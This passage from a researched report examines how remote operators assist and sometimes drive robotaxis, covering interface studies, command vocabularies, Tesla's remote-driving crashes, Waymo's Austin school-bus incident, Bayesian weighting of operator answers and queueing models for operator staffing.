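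Bogg and Birrell therefore had good reason to expect that operators would miss more problems without an alert. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), they asked 24 people to monitor three, five, seven and nine cars in separate 15-minute trials. Each car was shown as a video of a simulated drive around Coventry, England, with text giving the reason for any stop and a timer showing how long it had lasted. A coloured border was green while the car moved and turned amber after it had stood still for ten seconds. Red meant that the car could not determine whether it would be able to move again. Participants only had to decide which cars needed help and pass them to an imaginary second operator.

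In each trial, one car's last stop had no amber alert, so its border did not change even though the car stood still for much longer than ten seconds. Half of these stops were dilemmas designed to prompt a call for help, such as a car that stayed put after the light turned green, and half needed no help. People intervened significantly more often without the alert in both kinds of stop.

Bogg and Birrell attribute this to the tension people feel over unfinished tasks (the Zeigarnik effect) and their frequent preference for acting over waiting (action bias). They argue that the amber border eased both by making the car seem aware of its situation. The likelihood of an intervention rose with the length of the stop (correlation 0.83). More than half of unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average, with no progress updates for the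 operator.

A simpler explanation is that participants had learned that green meant a moving car. A green border around a car that had stood still for half a minute contradicted the video and the timer, so it was reasonable to suspect a fault. An experiment in which one group never saw amber alerts would help separate the two explanations.

The study recommends confirming when a car is performing as expected and sending no message when it is unsure. This is risky because an operator would also get no message if the connection dropped or the software crashed. A car should therefore report when it is unsure.

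The text messages influenced participants even more than the border did. Participants helped 92% of the time when the message included a request for help, and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Following a correct message is sensible, and these figures do not measure how often people would follow a wrong one. But they suggest that a fluent, mistaken summary could lead an operator to settle on an answer before looking properly at the scene.

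### Keeping the evidence beside the summary

The display in Coventry put the video, the reason and the timer together, which is worth copying. An operator who has to open another panel to check a summary will often skip the check, especially when the queue is long. The camera picture should therefore be larger than the text and appear at the same time.

Each statement in the summary should also link to its evidence. If the text reads "lorry unloading, oncoming lane clear", selecting the first phrase could outline the lorry and play the clip of its driver walking off with a parcel. Selecting the second could show how far along the lane the sensors can detect a car. If the software has no evidence for a phrase, it should leave the phrase out or mark it as a guess. When it cannot find the cause of a stop, showing "cause unknown" is more useful than showing the most likely of several poor explanations.

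Links to evidence do not help with things the software missed, because a briefing like FleetAgent's can draw only on what the car detected. The interface should show that limit where it applies.

All this gives the operator more to read. According to the IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*, participants in the wider Coventry study found clear, timely information helpful but too many messages distracting.

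## Giving the answer, from a yes or no to remote driving

Once the operator understands the scene, they can settle a single fact and leave the rest to the automated driving system (ADS), take over most of what the ADS does, or do something in between. The table lists seven forms of answer in order of increasing human control. Most of the examples use the robotaxi behind the double-parked lorry.

| Form of answer | Example | What the operator must know | What stays with the machine |
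|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | "The lorry is parked" | What the object or signal is | Deciding whether and how to pass, and driving |
| Approving a plan | "Yes, cross the line" | Whether this plan is legal and sensible | Timing, driving, and refusing if the way is blocked |
| Choosing among paths | "Pass it, don't turn back" | How the options differ | Finding the paths and driving the chosen one |
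| Correcting perception | Marking a shadow as free space | What the machine has misread | Planning again from the corrected picture |
| Placing waypoints | Three points leading past the lorry | The width of the gap and the room to rejoin the lane | Checking the points, then working out the exact path and speed |
| Drawing a trajectory | A complete path with speeds | All of that, plus the car's size and how traffic will move | Steering and braking to follow the path |
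| Remote driving | Steering around the lorry | Whatever a driver in the car would need, moment by moment | Carrying out the commands, sometimes with automatic braking |

Approving a plan takes more knowledge than answering a question, because the operator has to judge the whole manoeuvre. In its letter to Markey, Motional describes a car stuck in a congested pick-up area. The operator can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage.

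When the software finds several possible paths, it can offer them all to the operator. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) call this collaborative planning in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*. It takes little effort, but it doesn't help if the software cannot find a suitable path.

Correcting the car's perception may take only a tap or two, but it can change the car's behaviour more than a row of waypoints would. In the prototype from *Guiding, not Driving*, the operator can select an object and label it as free space, a static object or a moving one, and the car then plans as if the label were true. Brecht and colleagues ask how long such a correction should last. If an operator marks a cloud of steam as free space and a cyclist rides into it ten seconds later, the car must not keep treating the road there as empty. It would be safer to attach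 the correction to the steam than to the road, and to delete it once the car has passed.

Tener and Lanir propose that operators should be able to override a logical constraint, such as a shadow or a solid line, but never a physical one, such as a wall or a deep puddle. The rule works well for walls, but a car that cannot distinguish deep water from a wet road cannot classify the constraint as logical or physical, and it is likely to request help in such cases.

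Waypoints and trajectories can look much the same on a screen, but the car still plans its own path between waypoints, whereas it only follows a trajectory. Brecht and colleagues therefore class trajectories as remote driving, even though nobody holds a steering wheel. Because the car does the steering in both cases, a slow network is less of a problem. Both forms work less well when traffic changes after the operator has finished drawing. One expert who tried the *Guiding, not Driving* prototype objected that plotting a path creates "something static in a dynamic world".

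In direct control, the simplest kind of remote driving, the car follows the operator's steering and pedal inputs. Under shared control, software overrides inputs that would cause a collision. Brecht and colleagues cite two studies in which this reduced collisions, but the operator may have to work out why the car has not followed an input. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024), Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer used a miniature vehicle to try another simplification, in which the operator sets the path and speed separately.

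### How long an answer takes

Few measurements exist of how long each form of answer takes. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" covers everything from cabin checks to suggested paths. At the seven-screen German workplace, people took about 17 seconds longer to set points around a parked vehicle than to let the automated vehicle cross a puddle. Placing the points probably accounts for some of that difference, but the scenes also differed.

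Whether the operator must keep watching after answering can matter more than how they answer. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to understand the scene and 3 to press "Bypass from left", and the car then needs 25 seconds to get past the lorry. An operator who can leave at once spends 13 seconds on the request, while one who must watch until the car is back in its lane spends 38. Driving the car past the lorry remotely at the same speed would take 35 seconds, including the 10 to understand the scene. Tener and Lanir acknowledge this problem and conclude that it is unclear whether commands save time. At Waymo, operators return to the pool once the car proceeds on their advice, which suggests that they don't usually watch the whole manoeuvre.

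### A vocabulary of commands

Software can offer commands as buttons only if both sides agree on what each one means. Tener and Lanir's first list, in 2023, had nearly 40 entries, including "Ignore this sign", and came mainly from brainstorming within their own design team. For their next list, in *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2024) consulted 17 people who had operated remote vehicles or helped to develop such systems. The participants watched nine simulated scenes, including a fallen tree, a police officer redirecting traffic and a passenger who felt ill, and were given a verbal description of a tenth, a flat tyre. For each scene, they named the commands they would use.

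The table groups the commands as the researchers did. The totals are the sums of the counts for individual commands.

| Category | Mentions | Most frequent commands |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 206 | Contact a third party (39), contact the passenger (38) |
| Route | 167 | Reroute (45), pull over (41), overtake or bypass (39) |
| Pace | 104 | Continue (51), progress slowly (19) |
| Other driving modes | 89 | Take manual control (72) |
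| Better view | 20 | Zoom or switch cameras (16) |
| Position within or between lanes | 17 | Move to the far right or left (10) |

About a third of the mentions concerned talking or signalling to people, so a menu of only driving commands would leave out much of what operators expect to need. Waymo gives some of this communication to a separate team in the United States, which deals with police, passengers and towing companies after a collision.

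In a study meant to find commands that would make manual control unnecessary, the single command participants named most often was "Take manual control". Habit may partly explain this, since seven of the participants had gained most of their experience operating military vehicles. Even so, Tener and Lanir accept that commands will not fully replace driving.

They later showed seven of the same people screens for three of the scenes. Most thought the commands were sufficient, but five were reluctant to press "Continue" in front of the fallen tree. One asked whether "Progress slowly" meant that the car would move a fixed distance or roll until told to stop, and suggested defining it as "move 0.5 meters and stop". Another proposed that the car move only while the operator holds the button down. Either would work, as long as every operator knows which one the company has chosen. By the time the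 operator gave a command to keep a set distance from the car in front, that car might have driven away.

In the later test, *Guiding, not Driving*, 14 experts clicked through a prototype of 175 screens covering three scenes. All but one thought that guiding a vehicle by commands was realistic and desirable. On a scale where 1 is best and 7 is worst, they rated the prototype's usability at 2.8, about the same as the benchmark for other systems, and the quality of its information at 3.5, somewhat worse than the benchmark of 3.0. One participant estimated that commands would handle seven in ten cases and the rest would need manual driving.

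The prototype consisted of still pictures, so participants could not judge the speed of other vehicles or draw a path freely. It also mostly left out what happens when something goes wrong. The participants' approval is good evidence that experienced operators would accept such a vocabulary, but no one has tested whether they could resolve real scenes faster or more safely with it than by driving remotely. *Introducing ROADS* compares several ways of assisting a car at roadworks but leaves out remote driving, so it will not answer that question.

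### Eight experts compare six concepts

Brecht and colleagues found that earlier studies compared other concepts only with direct control, and that just one of those studies tested a form of remote assistance. They held a workshop in Munich with eight specialists, three of whom worked for companies that provided remote operation. The specialists watched simulator recordings of five situations in which a car had stopped, rated six concepts for each situation and then ranked the concepts. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and tied concepts share a rank.

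| Concept | False obstacle in bad weather | Unmapped roadworks | Badly parked car at a junction | Double-parked car, solid line | Left turn through traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting perception | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Choosing among paths | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Waypoints | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trajectory | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Shared control | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Direct control | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

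The experts preferred assistance when the problem was static and easy to see, and remote driving when traffic kept changing or the car would need guidance over a longer stretch. They ranked correcting perception first in three situations and last in the other two. Half of them thought it could not solve the left turn, because it was unclear what the operator should correct. They ranked shared control last for the false obstacle, presumably because its collision avoidance would still brake for that obstacle.

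The three forms of assistance took the top three places for low mental demand, tolerance of network faults and low risk from an operator's mistake. The experts expected correcting perception to be quickest, but they expected shared control to be quicker than placing waypoints, even though it gives the operator more control. Direct control came first for controllability (how well an operator can judge a situation and act on it) and last on the other four measures.

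In a separate overall ranking, shared control came first because the experts thought it would work in the widest range of situations. Brecht and colleagues recommend combining it with path choice and perception correction, and dropping the other three concepts. This is a reasonable shortlist for a trial, but it rests on the opinions of experts who saw diagrams and didn't operate anything, and ranks don't show how large the differences are. The experts also assumed that in these situations operators could disconnect as soon as they had corrected a perception or chosen a path. If operators had to stay and watch, much of the expected time saving would disappear.

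These experts favoured remote driving most for left turns, and five of the seven people in Tener and Lanir's follow-up also preferred manual control for joining heavy traffic. But network delay also does the most harm during left turns.

### What companies permit

The companies that replied to Markey in February and March 2026 drew the line in different places.

| Company | What operators may do | Remote driving |
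|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | No |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path; sometimes direct the car to move or stop | No |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No, but it has a 2 mph tool for leaving a traffic lane, unused outside training as of February 2026 |
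| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car forwards or backwards | Yes, up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

Waymo built its tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained operator can prompt the car to creep forward a short distance at fixed steering angles. Tesla's operators can take direct control only after they have exhausted the other options. The car must also be moving at no more than 2 mph according to one part of the letter, and stationary according to another. Tesla checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts commands.

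Tesla counts its nudge as a separate command, not as remote driving. Waymo has the 2 mph tool but likewise says that none of its staff can drive a car remotely. By Shi and colleagues' criterion, the nudge and the tool would count as assistance only if the ADS still planned the movement. Neither company explains whether the ADS does.

### Three crashes under remote control

Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. They became easier to study in May 2026, when the company stopped redacting the crash descriptions it files with NHTSA.

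The first happened in Austin in July 2025. The ADS was not moving forward, so the safety monitor in the car asked for support. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator took over, sped up and drove over the kerb into a metal fence. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, reports a speed of 8 mph and an injury that did not require a hospital stay.

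In January 2026, also in Austin, a safety monitor requested help with navigation. According to the filing quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), the operator took control while the ADS was stopped and drove straight ahead. The car hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping its front left wing and tyre.

The third car stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* quotes Tesla's account that the car went onto a grassy slope during remote support, then hit "a hidden tree stump" as the operator tried to recover it. The car was travelling at 2 mph, and nobody was injured. Tesla's report of the crash was the first of its 22 incident reports to list the driver as remote.

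The published accounts don't describe what the operators could see, including which cameras were on their screens and how old the pictures were, or whether the software had detected the fence, the barricade or the stump. "Hidden" could mean that grass covered the stump or that no camera pointed at it. The accounts also omit whether automatic braking was active. If it was, it failed to prevent three collisions with stationary objects, and if it was off, the operators were driving without the main safeguard of shared control. Tesla logs all remote actions, so it could probably answer most of these questions.

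Part of the difficulty, at least at the barricade, may have been judging where the car ends. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field test of remote driving with full-size vehicles, 18 participants had to stop exactly at a line so that researchers could assess how well they perceived the front of the vehicle. Not feeling the vehicle move is a less likely cause at these speeds. *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology, reports that simulating the vehicle's motion brought no measurable benefit in slow driving.

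Crash reports would not mention the remote interventions that went well, so Electrek's remark that every intervention in them ended in a collision does not show how often interventions fail. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, and three crashes would be 3% of 100 takeovers but 0.1% of 3,000. Markey had asked Tesla to describe any crash in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla's letter, dated 26 March 2026, left out that question, although both Austin crashes had already happened. The company wrote that answering the remaining questions would reveal trade secrets.

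### Whether to keep remote driving

*What is worse than a back seat driver* (2026), a paper on the human factors of remote operation, proposes replacing the question "Can we teleoperate?" with "Under what conditions should we?" The second question suits the dispute better, because the case for remote driving is strong in some situations and weak in others.

Tesla argues that an operator can promptly move a badly positioned car without waiting for emergency services or a field worker. A stopped car on a fast road can cause a serious crash, and advice may be useless if the fault is in the part of the ADS that would have to act on it. The 10 mph limit also reduces the damage when something goes wrong, since a car at that speed has one-ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 mph. Waymo opposes remote driving but still built its 2 mph tool, which suggests that it sees the problem too.

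The first reason to exclude remote driving is that the operator lacks several things, including an up-to-date and complete view. The second is security. Interiano writes that neither Aurora's staff nor outsiders can control its trucks remotely, because the design does not allow it. Leaving out the function removes one route for an attacker, though it cannot rule out an attack on the truck's own software. Third, if remote driving is a last resort, operators will seldom do it and will be out of practice when they need it in the most difficult conditions.

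A company could compare the two risks for each stranded car. Let *h* be the harm per minute from leaving it where it is, *T* the minutes until a recovery crew arrives, *r* the chance of a crash under remote control and *D* the loss from such a crash. Driving it remotely is worthwhile when

*h* × *T* > *r* × *D*.

Suppose a crew needs 30 minutes, *r* is 2% and *D* is 1,000, so the right-hand side is 20. In a live lane on a fast road, *h* might be 10 per minute. The left-hand side would then be 300, and the operator should move the car. On a quiet dead-end road, *h* might be 0.1 per minute. The left-hand side would then be only 3, and the operator should wait for the crew. These numbers are invented, but a car parked at the end of a residential street would have to be badly in the way for waiting to be the worse choice.

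By this test, Tesla's crashes are poor examples for its argument. The Houston car was on a dead-end road, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was in danger. In both Austin crashes, a safety monitor was already in the car and, according to Engadget, was behind the wheel. If that is right, the monitor could have driven with a direct view of the fence or barricade, and there was no need to wait for a field worker.

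Slow remote driving is also unsuited to the busy junctions where experts most wanted it. At 10 mph, a car needs at least 3.4 seconds to cross 15 metres of road, during which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 47 metres. The operator would have to find a larger gap than the ADS needs, and judge it from a delayed picture.

Remote driving therefore has a narrow use, which is to move a stranded car out of a dangerous position when advice has failed and nobody on the scene can drive it. If the car is causing inconvenience but no danger, it can wait for the crew. The operator should drive it only to the nearest safe stopping place, with automatic braking active and a current view of the ground it will cross. If the braking system reacts to a false obstacle, the operator may need to override it, but only for that object.

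## Catching wrong answers

An operator who only answers a car's questions never touches its controls, but a wrong answer can still send the car where it should not go. The best-documented example is the school bus case in Austin, Texas. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating, but its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), makes the sequence of events fairly clear.

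### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, which are hinged stop signs, were extended on the driver's side. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central barrier, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

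An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. After stopping, the Waymo car sent an operator in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the Waymo car on its right before the operator answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

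The NTSB has not published what the operator saw, how long the answer took, whether the interface offered any choice besides yes and no, or how sure the software was about the signals. Waymo's operators can rewind the camera feeds, but nobody has disclosed whether this one did. The wrong answer has several possible explanations. Strobing lights go dark between flashes, so a still picture or jerky video could have shown them unlit. The three overtaking cars passed between the Waymo car and the bus and may have briefly hidden the stop arms. The operator may have seen other drivers going past and assumed the bus was not loading.

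Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the operator held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the advice. The operator probably did have a licence, since the office found that Waymo's unlicensed operators are abroad. A normal network delay is also an unlikely cause, because stop arms stay out for much longer than such a delay lasts. The picture could have frozen before the arms came out, which would explain the operator's answer, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

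The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far. The operator's answer was wrong, but the picture, the wording of the question and a design that let the car act on a single reply may all have contributed. Waymo is testing stop-arm lighting with the school district, so it may suspect that the lights were hard to read. Aurora's policy allows for such causes. Interiano writes that the company records every session and that its investigations of user errors can lead to changes in the operator's tools.

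The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the full report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB has since added a similar Austin incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, for a different reason. Waymo explained in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that a car which had stopped for a bus could move off again because the software determined that the car was in the bus's way. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the operator's wrong answer. The filing mentions other improvements to behaviour around school buses but does not list them, so it is unclear whether they included asking an operator.

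In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether that fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Neither article gives how many incidents involved an operator, so wrong answers could account for many of the later violations or only for this one. A software update aimed at the first fault would not prevent wrong answers.

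### What the machine can check for itself

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo, for example, wrote that its ADS can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate". Their assurance is believable when the sensors can measure the danger, as with a cyclist in the suggested path.

In Austin, no obstacle blocked the car's path. To reject the operator's "No", the car would have had to override it with its own reading of the lights, and it had sent the request because that reading was not fully certain.

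Waymo noted in its recall filing that the cars' sensors could still detect people while the cars were passing a bus. This does protect people, but a child may run out from in front of the bus too late for any car to stop. A car at 20 mph covers about 9 metres every second. Drivers have to wait at a school bus even when they can see nobody in the road.

The red-light case of January 2024, which Koopman attributes to an operator's command, shows the same limit, since the car's check for obstacles worked only after the car had entered the junction on red. Waymo's report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), confirms that the car moved off into a San Francisco junction on red. It then detected a moped on the cross street and braked. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and came to a stop in front of the car without touching it.

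The same report doesn't mention a remote operator and lists the driver type as "None". Waymo filed it because a passenger said the moped might have been damaged. A count of operator errors based on public crash reports would miss both this case and the Austin one, where there was no crash.

A wrong answer can also cause trouble that is hard to stop. In 2021, a Waymo taxi near Phoenix, Arizona, halted at a lane closed by traffic cones, and the company later admitted that its remote specialists had given incorrect guidance. BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* describes how the taxi, with a passenger inside, moved into an open lane and blocked the road. It drove away twice as a roadside crew approached, before a human driver took over. Waymo said the car had operated safely until the crew arrived. The taxi apparently hit nothing, so a check for collisions alone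 would not have counted the blocked road as a failure.

### How much a "No" should count

As far as outsiders can tell, the car in Austin treated the operator's answer as final. It could instead have treated the answer as evidence and combined it with its own estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how. Let *p* be the machine's estimate that the signals are active, *m* the share of active signals that operators miss, and *s* the share of inactive signals that they correctly recognise. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

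(*p* × *m*) / (*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *s*).

Suppose the machine is 90% sure that the signals are active, and operators miss active signals 2% of the time and correctly recognise inactive ones 98% of the time. The result is

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116,

or about 16%.

Counting cases shows why this is so high even though operators are right 98% of the time. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active in 900, and operators wrongly answer "No" in 18 of them. The signals are inactive in the other 100, and operators correctly answer "No" in 98. The car therefore receives 116 "No" answers, of which 18 are wrong. A "Yes" is much safer to accept because it agrees with the machine's initial estimate, raising the chance that the signals are active from 90% to 99.8%.

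A 16% chance of passing a loading bus is far too high for the car to go. If passing one counts as a loss of 10,000, as in the earlier example of a grave error, going ahead on this "No" carries an average loss of about 1,550. The loss from waiting a little or asking again might be 5, or 20 when operators are busy, so the car should do one of those instead.

A second "No" lowers the risk, but by less if the second operator could make the same mistake for the same reason. The last column in the table assumes that glare or a car in the way causes the second operator to miss half of the active signals that the first one missed.

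| Machine's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After a second, independent "No" | After a second "No" from the same poor view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% | 51% |

These rates are all invented, and error rates are likely to be higher in hard scenes. If operators miss 10% of active signals in the conditions where cars request help, and the machine estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, a single "No" still leaves a 48% chance that they are. The machine's estimate must also be accurate. If a car reports 90% but is correct only half the time, the table's first row applies, and the car would wait longer than it should.

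Asking an operator is useful even if the car discounts answers it did not expect. Here, the answer lowers the chance that the school bus's signals are active from 90% to 16%. A 16% chance of error is still too high for the car to pass the bus, though it would be acceptable for driving over a plastic bag.

### Questions that are harder to get wrong

The Austin question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus or that its lights were off. The interface could ask about the type of vehicle first and then ask "What are the red lights doing?", with "flashing", "off" and "cannot tell" as the choices. This adds a tap and perhaps a few seconds.

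The second wording also avoids suggesting an answer. In the Coventry monitoring study, participants followed the text message's cue more than 90% of the time. An operator who simply repeats the machine's guess adds no evidence, but the formula above would count the reply as an independent observation and raise the car's confidence estimate too much.

Hiding the machine's guess also has a drawback, because the guess helps the operator find the relevant detail. The display could outline the bus without labelling its lights, take the operator's answer, and reveal the machine's reading only if the two disagree. In the example, the operator would get a second look in 116 of the 1,000 stops. The display should then show the frames in which the software detected flashing, because asking only "Are you sure?" may teach operators to confirm their answer without looking again.

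With only two choices, an operator who cannot see the lights has to guess. Suppose 12 of the 18 wrong "No" answers and 8 of the 98 correct ones came from operators who were guessing, and all 20 would have chosen "cannot tell" if they could. That leaves 96 "No" answers, of which 6 are wrong, so the risk after a "No" falls from 16% to about 6%, but the car waits longer in those 20 stops. Operators who fear blame may also press "cannot tell" for easy scenes, which would fill the queue with repeat requests. A company that wants honest answers should not count every "cannot tell" as a failure.

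The evidence should appear beside the question. For flashing lights, it should be a close-up clip several seconds long, because a single frame might fall between two flashes. The clip should also show the stop arm, a second cue that doesn't blink. But a close-up hides the surroundings, including any children waiting to cross, so the wide view has to stay on the screen. Watching a four-second clip adds about four seconds to the request.

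### More proof before moving than before waiting

A correct answer can become dangerous within seconds, for example if a bus driver switches on the lights just after the operator reports that they are off. The car's permission to proceed should therefore expire, perhaps two seconds after the last picture the operator saw, and sooner if the car detects flashing lights or a moving stop arm. May Mobility's letter mentions controls against executing expired inputs, though in a passage about cybersecurity.

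A short expiry limit leads to repeat requests on a poor connection. With May Mobility's worst-case delay of half a second each way, sending the picture and the answer would take up one second of the two-second limit. An expiry limit would probably not have helped in Austin. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so the answer seems to have been wrong from the start.

A second operator is more useful against that kind of mistake. The second person should not see the first answer and, if possible, should get a different camera view or a newer clip, so that both are less likely to make the same error. If they disagree, the car stays where it is. To save work, the software can request a second answer only when the first would release the car. This adds 116 checks in the 1,000 stops, or about 19 minutes of operators' time at ten seconds each.

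A second opinion would also delay correct answers. If it held the car for an extra 30 seconds each time, the 98 stops with a correct "No" would add 49 minutes of waiting. Two independent operators would prevent nearly all of the 18 illegal passes. If both had the same poor view, they would prevent about 9, with a little over five minutes of unnecessary waiting for each pass prevented. That delay still seems worthwhile at a school bus, but less so if the stopped car is holding up an ambulance.

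These checks follow the general principle of requiring stronger proof for the choice that could do more harm. At a school bus, one "Yes" should keep the car stopped, but releasing it should take more than one "No". On a railway crossing, staying stopped is the more dangerous choice, so the software should need very good evidence before letting a car stay there.

The car can't wait forever for more proof, because a broken-down bus may stand in the road all morning. After two independent "No" answers, the 0.4% risk in the example still means an average loss of about 37 if the car passes. If the bus will probably leave within a minute and the loss from waiting that long is 20, the car should wait. If the bus is likely to stay for an hour, the loss from waiting will soon exceed 37, and the car should pass slowly.

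Information from the bus itself could also help, since glare in the car's cameras would not affect it. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have avoided school buses by using the online apps that track them. School Bus Fleet describes a product from HAAS Alert that lets buses send warnings to approaching drivers. A warning should keep the car stopped, but because some buses will have no transmitter and transmitters can fail, the car should not treat the absence of a warning as permission to go.

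According to Koopman, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and the company refused. He estimates very roughly that its cars broke school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers commit the vast majority of the district's thousands of violations, which is compatible with his estimate because human drivers far outnumber Waymo's cars. A pause would deprive Waymo of service at busy times of day, but avoiding only the streets where buses are loading would disrupt service less. That smaller restriction seems reasonable as long as nobody can explain why an operator mistook active signals for inactive ones.

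## Working out how many machines one operator can serve

Showing a longer clip or asking a second operator prevents some wrong answers but takes up operators' time, and a company has to decide how much of that time to pay for. Vehicles stand in the road waiting for help if there are too few operators, but a company that employs one per vehicle saves little over keeping a driver in each car. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, points out that the only cost advantage left would be lower wages from outsourcing. According to *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), no jurisdiction requires one remote operator for every automated vehicle.

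### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator could serve if requests never overlapped. The usual formula, from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without human attention, and handling time is what Olsen and Goodrich call interaction effort.

Suppose a car needs help after every 30 minutes of driving, and each request takes 45 seconds. One full cycle of driving and being helped lasts 1,800 + 45 = 1,845 seconds. The car occupies the operator for 45 of those seconds, or 2.4% of the time, so one operator could serve 1,845 / 45 = 41 such cars. In general,

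fan-out = (neglect time + handling time) / handling time = neglect time / handling time + 1.

The 1 at the end is the car that the operator is helping while the other 40 drive.

Doubling the neglect time to an hour or halving the handling time raises the fan-out to 81. But changing one often changes the other. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run for a long time unattended, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator gains nothing. A company can also lengthen the neglect time by making its machines drive more slowly, but that does not get more work done.

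Handling time also tends to rise with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing a machine, taking in its situation, planning what to do and expressing the plan as a command. They suspect that taking in the situation limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. If serving 41 cars made each switch harder and raised the handling time from 45 seconds to 60, the fan-out would fall to 31.

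Researchers can also measure fan-out directly by giving someone more robots than they can use and counting how many are working effectively at any moment. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, inferred the operator's effort from these measurements. In the example, if only 21 cars were active on average, the formula would give an effective handling time of 1,800 / 20 = 90 seconds. A company that had timed its requests at 45 seconds would then know that another 45 seconds per request were unaccounted for, perhaps spent switching between cars or waiting.

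With 41 cars, the operator would have to be busy every second of the shift, and each car would have to ask for help at the exact moment the operator finished with the previous one. Real requests sometimes come together and sometimes leave gaps. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (handling time + waiting time) + 1.

Waiting time includes the time a machine spends in the queue and any time it has a problem that the operator has not noticed. In their simulation, in which 12 people each supervised four drones, the correction cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the operator's support software. Cuts of that size would reduce 41 cars to between 14 and 26.

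Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in that simulation. They should matter less in a robotaxi pool, where the car requests help. But cars in a pool still queue, and how long each one waits depends on how many share the operator. The corrected formula cannot be used until that wait is known.

### What random arrivals do to the wait

Call centres have the same problem, and they solve it with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The simplest version needs several assumptions. Requests arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. Handling times vary, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The operator takes requests in order of arrival and never has a break, and no machine withdraws its request. If *u* is the operator's utilisation, meaning the share of time that requests take up, then

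mean wait = handling time × *u* / (1 − *u*).

Twenty cars that each request help every 30 minutes generate 40 requests an hour. If each request takes 45 seconds, the operator works 30 minutes of every hour, so *u* is 50% and the mean wait is 45 seconds.

| Machines | Work per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Mean wait if stopped machines send no new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 25% | 15 s | 12 s |
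| 20 | 30 min | 50% | 45 s | 35 s |
| 32 | 48 min | 80% | 180 s | 97 s |
| 41 | 61.5 min | Over 100% | Keeps growing | 209 s |

Going from 20 machines to 32 increases the work by 60% but quadruples the mean wait, because an operator cannot use earlier idle time to handle later requests. If three cars request help together at 9:20, two of them have to wait, even if the operator was idle at 9:10.

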